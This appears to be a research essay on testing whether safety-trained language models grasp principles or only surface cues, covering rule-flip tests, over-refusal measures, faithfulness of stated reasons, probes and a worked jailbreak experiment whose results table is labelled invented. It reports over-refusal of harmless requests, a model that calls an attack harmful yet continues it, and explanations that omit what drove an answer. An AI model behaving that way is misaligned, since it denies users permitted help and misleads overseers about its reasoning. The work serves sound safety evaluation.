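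The test needs both cases where changing the rule should change the answer and cases where it should not, because a model can get every case of one kind right and still make mistakes on the other. *Jev-Guard* (2026) used 30 of each to test a model with two outputs. The first output, which chose between "compliant" and "violation", was right under both versions of the rule in only 21 of the cases where the answer should change, but it got all 30 of the others right. The second, which labelled actions safe or unsafe, got all 30 of the cases where the answer should change right, but continued to label six permitted actions unsafe.

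Some verdicts change merely because a model is inconsistent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which two identical runs disagree:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}=P_{\text{flip}}-P_{\text{jitter}}$$

If 9% of verdicts change after an amendment and 6% change when nothing is altered, the amendment accounts for only 3 percentage points. Verdicts also depend on the surrounding text. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models gave significantly different verdicts on 65% to 79% of rules depending on whether they saw a rule alone or in a full set. The models tended to be more lenient with the full set, so an amended rule should be tested in the same document as the original.

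In these studies, the rule was in the prompt. To amend a rule that a model learned in training, a developer would have to retrain the model or state the amendment in the prompt. If the model then failed, it might have understood the original principle but not learned the amendment.

### Pair attacks with harmless look-alikes

After reinforcement learning for safety, one 7B model that Liu and colleagues tested blocked 99.9% of attacks but also refused 74% of harmless requests designed to look dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues left 100 harmless questions out of the training data, attack success fell to 2% or less, but over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%.

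To detect this, researchers can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that differs as little as possible. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses two measures for such pairs:

$$\text{FR}=\frac{\text{pairs with different responses}}{\text{all pairs}},\qquad \text{CFR}=\frac{\text{pairs with both responses correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a model handles 60 of 100 pairs correctly, refuses both requests in 30, answers both in 4, and in the last 6 answers the harmful request but refuses the harmless one. It blocks 90% of attacks, yet its flip rate (FR) is 66% and its correct flip rate (CFR) is 60%. A model that refuses everything scores zero on both rates.

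The pairs can introduce a new surface cue. If every harmless version says that the owner has given permission, a model could pass by detecting the word "permission", and an attacker could defeat it by falsely claiming to have permission. The harmless version also needs the same disguise as the attack.

### Compare what the model says with what it does

A model that has learned a principle should act on it as well as state it. Claude Mythos 5 failed this test in AISI's replays, where it called the attack harmful when asked but still continued it.

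*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests whether a model has learned a principle or a surface cue by changing a situation so that the usual safe action becomes harmful. For example, shutting down a machine is normally safe, but not if a patient depends on it to breathe. Some models kept choosing the usual action even when they correctly predicted the harm.

A model can also get better at recalling rules without getting better at using them. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about alignment. The researchers don't fully understand why.

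A mismatch between a model's words and conduct can have other causes, however. For example, the model may believe that the people in the scenario are not real. Consistency doesn't prove that a model learned the principle either, because a model that relies on the word "hack" may both condemn and refuse every request that contains it. This test therefore also needs cases where the cue and the principle lead to different responses.

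### Why a recited reason is weak evidence

A correct explanation for a refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the principle, because a model can learn to write a suitable reason after recognising a cue. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) treats its models' explanations as evidence of understanding because GPT-4o judged that about 99% of their reasons for refusing were correct. In Wang and colleagues' self-checking experiment, however, one model gave its own draft the lowest safety score and still sent it.

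Studies of faithfulness test whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. A common method is to add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Puduppully and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) as showing that plausible explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer.

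Whether a model discloses an influence on its answer may depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high disclosure rate for one kind of hint therefore doesn't show that a model's explanations are generally reliable.

Natural-language reasons are hard to check exactly, but Puduppully and colleagues could check every step of their models' mathematics by computer. The share of correct answers with invalid working was 0.5% on the longest problems seen in training and 31.6% on the hardest unfamiliar problems. About half of these invalid solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the working with the problem. The models were very small, but the result suggests that reasons which are reliable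 on familiar requests may not stay reliable under a new kind of attack.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make the reasons it gives worse. When Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on one maze-solving model, the share of its routes that were valid rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of those valid routes that had valid search records fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding refusals without checking the reasons for them could have a similar effect.

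Invalid reasoning can still help a model. In the mathematics experiments, jumbling the first part of the training solutions left no valid reasoning in the models' responses, yet mild jumbling hardly affected accuracy. Valid reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it had no influence on the model's answer.

A stronger test is to edit the written reason before the model answers. Suppose the model writes that the network's owner has not agreed, and a researcher changes this to say the owner has. If the model still refuses, that reason probably did not determine its answer. If it now helps, the reason affects its answer, but the researcher still has to test whether the model can work out the facts for itself when an attack disguises them.

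### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the basis of a decision in the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from that activity, such as whether a network's owner has consented. In an ablation, researchers remove or block part of the input or activity to see whether the decision changes.

Liu and colleagues mask one token of a request at a time and measure the effect on the probability of the refusal. In simplified form, the sensitivity to token $x_i$ is

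$$\text{TSS}(x_i)=\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde X^{(i)},y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

where $X$ is the full request, $\tilde X^{(i)}$ is the request with the token masked, and $A$ is the set of positions in the refusal $y$. A high score means that the refusal depends heavily on that token. It doesn't show whether the token is a cue, because masking "neighbour's" also removes a fact that the principle needs.

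Liu and colleagues used the highest-scoring words to write harmless training requests, which cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%. Using randomly selected words cut it to 35.3%. Choosing words by score helped, but random words achieved nearly two-thirds of the reduction.

A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers could change the activity that represents the owner's consent and see whether the refusal changes. They would also have to compare the result with random changes of the same size, because disturbing a network can alter its answers for unrelated reasons. This test would complement the behavioural ones by showing whether a refusal depends on consent, but researchers would first need to find where the model represents consent.

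### A worked experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether reasons protect a model against unseen attacks. Four copies of one model each receive a million tokens of training text:

- **Examples:** 5,000 harmful requests, each followed by 180 tokens of neutral text and a 20-token refusal.
- **Examples with reasons:** the same requests and refusals, with 180 tokens of fitting reasons in place of the neutral text.
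- **Examples with shuffled reasons:** the same again, but with each reason taken from a different request.
- **Principles alone:** documents that state and explain the rules, without any requests or refusals.

The token count excludes the requests, because the models don't learn to write them. All four copies also train on the same ordinary conversations, with 180 tokens of reasoning before each answer. The test has the same 180-token limit, so no copy can reason at greater length than the others.

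The same model should write all the reasons and documents. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training on reasons from a different model could lower accuracy on hard science questions, while reasons written by the model being trained preserved it better. None of the training material may describe the attacks used in the test.

The developer then tests each copy on ten attack families, with 200 harmful prompts per family and 200 harmless requests in the same disguises. One judge should score all the copies in one session. In one comparison, de la Fuente and Conmy saw an 8.3-point difference between two models shrink to 0.2 points when they measured both together.

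If an attack succeeds on 10% of 200 prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}}\approx0.021$$

or about 2 points. The true rate for that family could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The table gives invented results for the experiment, as attack success rates in per cent.

| Held-out family | Examples | With reasons | With shuffled reasons | Principles alone |
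|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 30 | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Persuasion | 44 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Past tense | 24 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Cipher | 40 | 10 | 12 | 34 |
| Other languages | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Code | 36 | 38 | 34 | 36 |
| Supplied opening | 28 | 22 | 24 | 30 |
| Many examples in the prompt | 14 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Request split across messages | 32 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| False authority | 26 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
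| **Average** | **28** | **18** | **22** | **23** |

Compared with examples alone, reasons that match their requests lower the average rate by 10 points, and shuffled reasons lower it by 6. Only the remaining 4 points can be attributed to the match between reason and request.

A claim about unseen kinds of attack has to treat each attack family as one observation, because 200 role-play prompts provide information about only one kind of attack. The 2,000 prompts per copy therefore amount to ten observations. Counting every prompt as an independent observation would make the 4-point difference look convincing, with a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.5.

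The ten differences between shuffled and fitting reasons range from −4 to 12 points, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The standard error of their average is 6.1/√10, or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the content of the reasons makes no difference against new families.

Ten times as many prompts per family would lower the standard error only to about 1.6 points, while four times as many families would lower it to about 1.0. These estimates assume that the families are independent and typical of future attacks. An adaptive attacker would also use code instead of spreading attempts across the families, and code succeeds 38% of the time against the copy trained with reasons.

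The developer should repeat the training from several starting points. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Testing the copies again after further harmless training would also be useful. De la Fuente and Conmy found that such training erased up to 88% of the improvement in conduct in a model that had learned from example responses alone, but at most 39% in a model that had first been trained on documents about its principles. This result comes from a single run and concerns conduct, not jailbreaks.

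### Controls missing from published comparisons

Safety studies rarely include shuffled reasons of equal length as a control. For example, *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that one model responded safely to 94% of jailbreaks after training on reasoning about policies, compared with 67% after traditional safety training. The paper suggests that the reasoning helps models understand policies instead of learning surface rules. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because a model that benefited only from thinking longer could score the same.

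Many comparisons also lack harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks, equal amounts of training text, or repeated training runs. They often include too few attack families as well. Zhang and colleagues used 50 harmful questions per attack, so a 10% success rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They tested only two kinds of disguised attack, so even thousands of questions would have provided little evidence about a third kind.
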